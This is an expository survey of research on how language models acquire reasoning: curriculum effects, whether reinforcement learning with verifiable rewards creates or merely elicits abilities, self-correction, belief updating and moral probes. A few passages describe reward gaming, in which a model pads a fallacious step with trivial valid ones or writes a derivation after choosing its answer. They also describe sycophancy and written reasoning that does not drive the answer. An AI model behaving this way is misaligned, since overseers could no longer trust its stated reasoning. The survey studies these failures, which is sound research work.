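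Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. All the models went through the same sequence of internal phases, and sorting mainly changed which text they processed during each phase. The sequence therefore seems not to depend much on the order of the data, which fits the finding that mathematical skills emerge in a school-like order from jumbled text. But these phases are statistical descriptions of training, and models that share them may not acquire reasoning skills in the same order.

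A more drastic change is to teach a model logic before it sees any language. For *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 rules of inference, including modus ponens, and wrote a program that builds formal derivations from them. The program works backwards from a conclusion. For example, it can start with "Q or P" and derive it from the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". It then replaces some of these premises with others that imply them, applying up to ten rules in all. It also makes copies of each derivation with different letters, so a model can't rely on particular symbols.

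The model received the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to be reached, and had to write the next step. After about 2.5 billion tokens of this training, Cheng and colleagues kept the main layers of the network but replaced the parts that read and write symbols, because English needs a different vocabulary. They then trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained three other models on the same text. One started from random weights, one had first been trained to match brackets, and one had first been trained on operations such as sorting.

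They tested all four on 17 of Liu and colleagues' simple and composite tasks:

| First stage of training | Final average accuracy | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| Sorting and similar operations | 76.8% | 11.09 |
| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the differences in the last column amount to about 0.01 in loss. The model trained first on brackets and the one trained first on derivations predicted text equally well, but their accuracy differed by seven points. Loss can therefore fail to reflect differences between models as well as changes within one model.

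The model that began with derivations also reached 80% average accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model with no first stage. However, the model with no first stage finished at 77.3%, so its accuracy must have fallen after reaching 80%. When accuracy fluctuates like this, the point where it first reaches 80% depends partly on luck, so the final gap of ten points is stronger evidence than the difference in tokens.

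The models had the same architecture and were trained on the same English text, so the first stage is the most likely cause of the difference. A longer warm-up alone doesn't explain it, because the other two kinds of practice used about as many tokens. But each result comes from a single full training run, and Zhao and colleagues' work on random seeds suggests that two runs can end up far apart by chance. Cheng and colleagues repeated the first 10 billion tokens of English with three seeds, but they used those runs to check that the layers were organised similarly, which provides little evidence about whether the accuracy advantage would recur.

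Surprisingly, the clearest gains were in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, where the model beat the next-best model by 5.5 to 6.7 points. Cheng and colleagues did not test reasoning in natural language, so it remains unknown whether training on thousands of symbolic derivations helps a model use modus ponens in English. The results do suggest that practice with formal structure can speed up the learning of other skills, perhaps because both require keeping track of where each symbol is. The effect also lasted. After 100 billion tokens of English, the middle layers of this model still differed more from those of the ordinary model than the middle layers of the other two did.

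### The reach of the evidence

Outside researchers can't tell whether the shared order extends to frontier models, because those models' checkpoints aren't public. The order holds across a thirtyfold range of sizes, which is some reason to expect larger models to begin similarly. But the lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the smallest model and the largest, so agreement might weaken further over a wider range. Cheng and colleagues' result comes from an even smaller model, with about 254 million weights.

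The tasks also limit the evidence. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a model with a billion weights could eventually learn, so that the smaller models would have learning curves. Such tasks can show when a model starts to handle a single conditional, but not when it can construct a long proof or find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument. In a much larger model, those abilities may emerge only after the first trillion tokens, or only during post-training.

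## Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or brings it out

After pretraining, a model often solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes later and makes the successes more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits RLVR with much of the recent progress of language models in maths and programming, but argues that it adds no reasoning the base model lacked. If this is right, a sharp rise in scores during RLVR shows when the model became reliable at something it could already do after pretraining.

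### Guess and check

RLVR repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, picking each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. An algorithm changes the weights so that the correct answers become more probable and the wrong ones less.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, how much an answer changes the model's weights depends on how its reward compares with the average for its group. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. (The standard version then rescales these numbers.) If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every difference is 0 and the weights don't change, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

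A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will get at least one right answer in a group of 16 about 28% of the time, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards soon has a success to reinforce. If the model solves the problem on one attempt in a million, only about one group in 60,000 contains a success.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) set up an experiment in which RLVR clearly brings out something already learned. They trained small transformers to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples were long and kept a running tally, and the rest gave only the answer. Pretraining taught the models to use the tally, but they wrote it out only about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. Their most probable response was a short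 guess, so even after millions of examples, their accuracy measured on that response was no better than chance.

Of 100 such answers, the 25 long ones are all correct, and so are about half of the 75 short ones. If the next round of training uses only the correct answers, long ones make up 25 out of 62.5, or 40%. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a model's most probable response changes from short to long once the long share passes about one third. In this idealised case, a single round raises the accuracy of the most probable response from 50% to 100%, although the share of long answers rises by only 15 percentage points. Their real models also improved almost at once if pretraining had gone on long enough.

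### Whether rare success is competence

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts (pass@1), the chance of at least one correct answer is 28% in 16 independent attempts (pass@16) and 99.4% in 256 (pass@256). Whether someone thinks the model can do the problem will therefore depend on how many answers they see.

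Some of those successes may be luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a school maths set, and for five of the six clear cases on AIME. The team also tested the models on programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every check.

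The rare successes are often real solutions, but they fall short of reasoning competence in the sense of a stable ability. The model can't necessarily identify which of its 256 answers is right, and pass@k doesn't test this, because it counts a problem as solved if any answer is correct. But Millière and Rathkopf argue that a system can have a competence that some auxiliary factor keeps it from showing. A success rate of 2% could mean that the model has the whole method but usually starts badly, or that it has a poor method that occasionally works. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to find out why the other 98% of answers fail.

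### The argument that RLVR only elicits

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR versions on maths, programming and problems with pictures. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model solves a problem at least once in a large but affordable number of attempts, the problem is within its reach.
2. RLVR models do better on a single attempt, but their base models catch up and overtake them within tens or hundreds of attempts.
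3. Almost every problem that the RLVR model solves is one that the base model also solves.
4. The RLVR model's written solutions are ones that the base model would be quite likely to produce.
5. So RLVR makes existing lines of reasoning more frequent and does not supply new ones.

Given 128 attempts at each problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of one maths benchmark than its RLVR version did. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

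Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16% and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. After RLVR, it solves A on 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has about tripled to 47.5%, and its average pass@256 has fallen by about half to 50%.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. This supports the argument by showing that pass@k can reflect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve.

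Each premise is open to objection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) would reject the first. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, they say that a model lacks a capability if its success rate is below about 2.3% and has it if the rate is at least 12.5%. The lower figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 failures and no successes, the true rate is probably below 3/128. By this standard, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time lacks the capability to solve it. Yet the model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), which puts it within Yue and colleagues' boundary.

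Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, accept the second premise for the benchmarks used but think these benchmarks bias the result. The base models could already solve most of the problems in enough attempts, perhaps because pretraining had included similar ones, so RLVR gave them little need to learn anything else. An average over easy and hard problems can also hide gains on the hard ones. The third premise has the same weakness because it compares solved problems from the same benchmarks.

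The evidence for the fourth premise is thin. It comes from the perplexity of solutions to two AIME problems. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a low value can hide a few tokens that the base model would almost never produce. If the base model gives a probability of 1% to each of five tokens in a 1,000-token solution and 100% to each of the rest, the perplexity is 1.02, barely above the minimum of 1, but the model would write that solution only once in ten billion attempts.

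### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for such decisions. They used RLVR to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion weights, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They then had both models process the same text and compared their most probable next tokens. They used the RLVR model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The combination scored 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Each token from the RLVR model also affects what the base model writes next, and the average response grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

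The RLVR model nearly always began with "Alright", so they also tried making the base model start with that word and continue without help.

| What produces the answers | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at the disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model with the RLVR model's tokens at the disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
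| RLVR model | 19.32% | 100% |

The "Alright" result is the best evidence here for elicitation. The word contains no mathematics, so any improvement after it came from abilities the base model already had. The exact share is less certain, because starting with "Alright, I" recovered only 17%.

The borrowed tokens are harder to interpret. The base model wrote 96% of the text, but the RLVR model had to process each entire partial solution to determine where to step in and what to write. Similarly, a chess novice could choose most of the moves in a winning game while relying on a master's skill to know when to overrule the others.

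In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary content words. Copying a simple habit from the RLVR model did not help. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait", a word that model often wrote before checking its work, the base model's score fell to 4.48%. In this experiment, much of the gain therefore came from a few choices that depend on context. RLVR changed the weights that produce those choices, but the choices improve the score only because the base model can continue competently from them.

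With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.64% of the problems, the RLVR model 61.40% and the combination 67.50%. The combination's lead over the RLVR model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. So the RLVR model's own pass@k understates how useful its choices are, which is a further problem for the second premise. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove RLVR created solutions that were unavailable to the base model.

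### Better steps and longer chains

Benchmarks such as AIME make it hard to tell what a model had learned before RLVR. Researchers who think RLVR can create abilities have mostly used invented tasks, where they can control what the model learns beforehand.

Wang and colleagues start from the arithmetic behind apparent jumps in exact-match scores. If errors are independent, raising a model's per-step success rate from 30% to 70% raises its success rate on five-step problems from 0.24% to 16.8%.

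The study tested this on four artificial systems of algebra. In one, a model adds triples of letters position by position, with A counting as 0, B as 1 and so on, starting again after Z. Adding A, C, Z and B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families trained only on single operations and were then tested on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed on all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after RLVR, with an average of about 60%. The models' accuracy on the separate steps also predicted their success on whole chains well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

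Since the training contained no chains, the models must already have had some way of linking steps, and training improved the steps themselves. The result is a good example of how RLVR can make a hopeless problem manageable without teaching a new method. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

### Learning to combine

Yuan and colleagues found a case where better steps were not enough. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, they showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model saw only the names and had to work out results such as func_2(func_16(x)), which applies func_16 and then func_2. They trained it on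 combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on single functions, the model's accuracy on single functions reached about 90%. If errors in individual steps were the only obstacle, it should have solved about 0.9² = 81% of the problems that combine two functions. It solved fewer than 25% of them, and almost none of the longer combinations. RLVR on pairs of functions raised accuracy on unseen combinations of three from 5% to around 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%.

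The training method mattered as well as the data. After repeated fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, the model reached 15% on unseen pairs, compared with 64% after RLVR. The fine-tuned model never passed 2.6% on triples.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic Countdown operations, but had practised combining only on strings, solved 35% of the problems at the third level of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR taught a general skill of combining. That seems fair because the model did so badly on pairs before, but the skill was incomplete. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to getting each function right 80% of the time. At that rate, the model would solve 51% of triples, but it solved only about 27% in that comparison.

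Other studies also found that practising skills separately often fails to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on isolated maths skills that did not reliably carry over to problems needing two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same with operations on data structures, such as arrays. These results don't necessarily contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, whose chains looked like ordinary algebraic expressions, a form the models may already have known how to work through.

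Studies conflict more directly over whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills if it has never practised combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems, passing each result on to the next. RLVR helped considerably if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the models could do the separate parts. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The reward signal may partly explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on pairs, some of which it could already solve, whereas a model that starts with chains of three or more may never produce a correct answer to reinforce.

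A model can also learn to merge steps into one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar in which a model shortens strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". These rules reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". RLVR first made the model better at applying single rules. Later the model began to go straight from "bae" to "a", which was not one of the primitive steps it had trained on, and around iteration 12,500 such merged steps overtook the single ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* adds that fine-tuning on correct solutions produced many invalid shortcuts, while RLVR concentrated on valid ones. It also reports that this depended on pretraining that organised the single rules into a procedure, rather than only exposing the model to them.

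### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose problems that the starting model could not solve at all. The problems come from Manufactoria, a game where players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen a solution before. In one group of problems, the program had to accept any tape containing a certain sequence of colours.

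Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another open model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. By the rule of thumb above, 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below about one in 4,000. Ordinary RLVR didn't improve the model, as expected with no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This partial credit soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every case. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed almost flat for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

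They call the rise grokking, although the model had not first memorised its training examples, as networks do in the usual cases. The long wait has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a single adjustable number controls the probability p of success on one problem, through the usual S-shaped (logistic) function. Gradient training on the average reward then gives

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

When the probability of success, p, is 0.5, it grows about 60,000 times as fast as when p is 0.001. The rescaling in GRPO weakens this effect but does not remove it. A steady learning rule can therefore produce a plateau followed by a steep rise, so the rise alone does not prove that the model suddenly discovered a strategy.

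The result is still the strongest counterexample to the claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model, because the base model had found no solution even in a generous number of attempts. However, the researchers had to give partial credit during training, and the same recipe failed on a harder group of Manufactoria problems. Training first on easier problems worked only when those problems resembled the target. Practice at matching colour patterns led to success, but equally difficult practice at treating colours as digits did not.

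Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single complications, such as gravity or a moving box, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined certain pairs of them, up from near zero. Its success rate stayed near zero on special cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball that bounces in a repeating path. *OMEGA* likewise found almost no improvement on maths problems that required a new strategy.

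### Old steps, new abilities

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model could already produce a correct solution. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any solution. Yue and colleagues recognise this and use realistic limits, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts, but any limit makes "already present" a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues draw the line between creating reasoning and bringing it out elsewhere, and readily agree that RLVR may add no new knowledge.

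Treating the reliable combination of old skills as nothing new sets a very high standard for novelty. A long proof may consist entirely of familiar steps such as modus ponens, but few people would say that someone who has just learned modus ponens can already write the proof. If reasoning competence is a stable ability, then a model that goes from solving a type of problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it nearly every time has gained a competence, even if every step is old. But some gains in reliability amount to much less. The word "Alright" raised the base model's score without any change to its weights, so a poor start accounted for part of what looked like missing competence.

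Part of the dispute is factual, and experiments provide fairly clear evidence that RLVR can produce solutions the starting model does not reach in any practical number of attempts. It can also teach a model to combine skills it previously used only one at a time. In both cases, the experiments gave the model something to build on, such as partial credit or pairs it sometimes solved. These results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. Yue and colleagues studied ordinary runs and mostly found that existing solutions became more frequent.

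Longer training might change that. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 decline as one run continued, and sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k only slightly. But Sun and colleagues cite a study of prolonged RLVR in which a model learned letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. They also argue that a hard problem may need hundreds or thousands of training steps before the first breakthrough, and that training on a large mixed collection rarely repeats the same hard problem often enough. If so, an ordinary run could seem only to bring out existing abilities because it spent too little time on hard problems to create new ones.

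Model size is an even larger gap in the evidence. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion weights, and the main controlled experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion. A stronger base model occasionally solves more problems, which gives RLVR more to reinforce but leaves fewer problems on which researchers could show that an ability was new. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR on a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

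## Whether training instils standards or only right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a model far more reliable, but it gives the same reward to a model that follows a rule of inference as to one that only conforms to it. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond correct answers to tell the two apart.

### Signs of sensitivity to a standard

One sign that a model has learned standards of reasoning, and not only right answers, would be that it can detect an invalid step in an argument. The test has to include valid arguments too, since a model that rejects every argument will catch every fallacy. Another sign would be that the model corrects its own errors, preferably without a hint and without introducing errors into correct work.

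A model that is sensitive to norms of reasoning should also revise its conclusions when it loses the grounds for them. Suppose it has concluded from the rain that the pitch is wet, and from the wet pitch that the match is off. If it then learns that the rain missed the pitch, it should give up both conclusions, unless it has other grounds for them, and keep its unrelated beliefs. The model should also apply a norm when the usual wording is absent. For example, it should infer that the ground is wet from "You never get rain here without wet ground. It's raining", even though neither sentence contains "if".

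None of these four proves that a model has standards, because each is still only behaviour, and a model can imitate the many teachers in its training text who correct mistakes. But a shortcut that produces right answers will often fail at one of them.

### What each training signal rewards

Suppose a new drug works. An essay argues that if the drug works, patients recover, that patients recovered, and that the drug therefore works. The conclusion is true, but the argument affirms the consequent.

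Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, even when that text contains fallacies. In fine-tuning on human preferences, a model can score well by agreeing with a rater who already believes that a drug works. Researchers call this sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) proposes to measure it with Bayes' theorem, which determines how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Any shift towards the user's opinion beyond that amount would count as sycophancy.

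Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a correct answer, such as "the drug works", whatever argument leads to it. Rewarding correct steps comes closer to teaching the standard of valid reasoning, because a checker can mark down a fallacious step. But if the reward is the share of valid steps, a model can add 19 trivial steps, such as "patients recovered, so patients recovered or it rained", to one fallacious step and still score 95%. Even if every step must be valid, the model can choose its answer first and then write a valid derivation that played no part in the choice.

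Training may not lead a model to use these loopholes, even though the signal permits them. A model may learn sound reasoning because it also produces right answers.

### Written reasoning that the answer does not need

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how final-answer rewards affect written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on tasks such as small sudoku puzzles and rearranging grids of numbers. Their main results are for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on 40 tasks.

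Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), shows how much the answer depends on the written chain. They cut the chain off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 throughout the chain, CIR is 0, because the chain did not change the probability. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

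Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a chain of reasoning is clear enough for someone else to use. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the chain with the stated answer removed and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree.

RLVR improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

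Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, immediate answers were on average 5 points more accurate than answers after written reasoning. On tasks where either measure ended high, answers after written reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

A model with a low CIR may still have reasoned its way to the answer internally, as Wang and colleagues' networks did when they joined two facts without naming the link. In that case, its written argument is poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

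The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they fine-tuned the model before RLVR on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been near zero, using reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. With 512 examples per task, CIR after RLVR was around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was around 0.75 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples. Even two or eight examples raised SR to nearly 0.5.

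The other remedy, adding CIR or SR to the reward, needed no expert examples. Rewarding one generally improved the other without lowering accuracy. A model could inflate its SR score by restating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring.

However, neither CIR nor SR measures whether the reasoning is valid. Both could be high for a fallacious chain such as "The ground is wet, so it rained", if the chain determined the model's answer and a reader could predict the answer from it. The remedies make the answer depend on the written reasoning and make that reasoning legible, so someone can check it against a standard, but they don't reward meeting the standard.

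### Computing a sum and checking one

A model may also apply a rule when it produces an answer but not when it judges one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. All four could add two single-digit numbers perfectly. The researchers showed them worked solutions to simple word problems and had them continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Each wrong solution had a correct counterpart, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly.

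When only one number was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%. When the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all four models did badly. A general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights judged only 12% of the pairs correctly.

The cause was a set of attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These heads compare the two written numbers with each other but not with the true sum. The researchers changed the model's verdicts on the repeated errors by replacing the activity of just six heads with activity from a solution whose error the model could detect.

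The Qwen model's own result, 13, became readable only in the higher layers, after the check had taken place. When the researchers added activity from layer 22 to layer 1, accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%. The model had the information it needed to detect the error, but it arrived too late for the check to use.

This bears on Boghossian's taking condition, that a thinker draws a conclusion because it takes the premises to support it. In these models, the parts that judge a sum are largely separate from the parts that compute it, so a judgement of correctness can't guide the computation. But the finding covers only small models and single-digit addition, and the models had to judge immediately. A model that writes the sum out again can use its own "13" as input and compare it with the 16 on the page.

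### Correcting errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for self-correction in 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The models received problems in maths, code, logic and general knowledge, together with reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In one setting, a stronger model or another tool had prepared this reasoning, while in the other it came from the model's own failed attempt. The prompt usually ended with "Wait,", and the model continued from there.

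In 231 of 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a dataset, the model recovered at least once from someone else's error, and in 154 of 240 it recovered at least once from its own. A single recovery is a low bar, because one of the datasets has more than 9,000 items and the researchers count every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. The trend is better evidence, since accuracy on someone else's prepared errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. This figure pools three model sizes, so it combines the effects of larger models and longer training.

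The results were more mixed for the models' own errors. On school maths, training compute correlated at 0.75 with how often a model said it had made a mistake, but at only 0.26 with accuracy. The models learned to say they had made errors well before they could reliably correct them. The questions were also unusually hard, because the test used only those that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

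Essential AI found a simple formula for what "Wait," contributes on one set of maths problems:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of responses in which the model acknowledges an error, a is its accuracy when the prompt contains "Wait, I made a mistake", and b is its accuracy when the prompt has no such trigger and the model doesn't acknowledge an error. If e is 0.4, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. Once a model acknowledges an error, it does about as well as when the prompt states one. Further pretraining makes this acknowledgement more frequent.

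However, the test contains no correct reasoning, so a model that always announced a mistake would always be right. Zhang and colleagues' result with another base model makes this worry more serious, because inserting "Wait" into its ordinary solutions by a fixed rule lowered its score. The original test does show that something like self-correction begins before any reinforcement learning, and that models can recover even without a trigger. But a tester would have to measure how often models abandon correct work to show that they respond to errors and have not just learned that "Wait" precedes a different answer.

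### Keeping beliefs consistent after a change

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world in which they could calculate how a rational reasoner would change its beliefs. They took people, places and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

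They then changed one fact in the model by a short burst of extra training, and compared the result with a Bayesian reasoner that had the same data. That reasoner finds the probability of an occupation by considering every possible university:

P(politician) = Σ P(politician | university) × P(university)

Suppose 60% of people from one university become politicians and 10% of people from elsewhere do. If the probability that someone attended that university rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the probability that she is a politician should rise from 0.125 to 0.575.

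The model learned the new facts, and its beliefs about other people hardly changed. But when a new fact should have changed the most probable answer to a linked question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. Its probabilities were already incoherent before it learned the facts. Those for a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but they missed by about 0.22 before and 0.23 after.

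Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not require a model to learn to revise its beliefs properly when it gets new information, because neither pretraining text nor the labels used in fine-tuning on human preferences change over time. They also mention some contrary evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable. Their experiment edits the model's weights directly, so a failure could come from the editing method. The model they tested was also small and lacked basic logical skills that larger models have.

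Giving a model evidence in the prompt is a fairer test of how it revises beliefs. Bayes' theorem then requires

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds start even, two pieces of evidence with ratios of 9 and 1/3 bring them to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%, in either order.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested purely pretrained models from five families and found that larger, more capable ones updated their beliefs more coherently. This counts against the claim that pretraining teaches nothing about revising beliefs. The training text, though fixed, contains many examples of people responding to evidence, and a model has to predict what they write next.

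Other results are less favourable. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating was roughly Bayesian but deteriorated over long interactions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that in simulated trials, models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but the order of the evidence affected the results when it should not have. Convictions became much less likely when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Such deviations remained even when the models were told to follow Bayes' theorem, as one might expect if stating a rule is different from applying it.

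The first two of these studies measure the correlation between the model's changes in belief and the changes that Bayes' theorem requires. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead measured the distance from the correct probabilities and found large gaps after only a few pieces of evidence. Relying on the models' updates reduced success on the tasks by at least 30%. In a game of twenty questions, the gap narrowed substantially when the models used their reasoning modes.

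The same study found that models gave consistent probabilities when they could see their earlier judgements, but not across separate conversations. It concludes that they can apply elementary rules of probability but lack a lasting common representation to apply them to. If so, a model may keep its judgements coherent within a conversation without having one stable set of beliefs across conversations.

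### Moral contrasts inside a model

Moral standards raise the same problem, since a model can give an acceptable verdict by reacting to words such as "betrayed". Researchers can study this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in that activity by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the property as present if the total is high enough.

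Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, saved every 1,000 steps. Some of the sentence pairs he used differed in one morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Others differed in milder words whose moral significance depended on context, as when someone lies to their parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Comparison pairs differed in sentiment or grammar.

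| Contrast | Accuracy from vocabulary alone | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral difference in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the single-word contrasts as emerging abruptly and the contextual ones gradually. The single-word probe passed 70% between one checkpoint and the next, but it was still at about 75% at step 1,000 and didn't reach 94% until step 4,000, so the rise was fast but not instantaneous.

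The order in the table also matches how well a classifier can do from vocabulary alone, as he acknowledges. His better evidence for contextual encoding comes from a probe trained on three kinds of context and tested on a fourth that shared almost no contrasting words with them. At the end of pretraining, this probe scored 85%, against 60% for a classifier given only the vocabulary. In the early checkpoints, the probe's score rose from 55% to around 82% by step 9,000 and then levelled off.

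A probe can find a moral contrast in a model's activity even if the model never uses that contrast when it answers. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether the verdicts change. In an exploratory test of this kind on a larger model, the layers where the contrast was easiest to read and the layers where changes most affected the verdicts were in different parts of the network, but the result was unstable and the test lacked a proper control.

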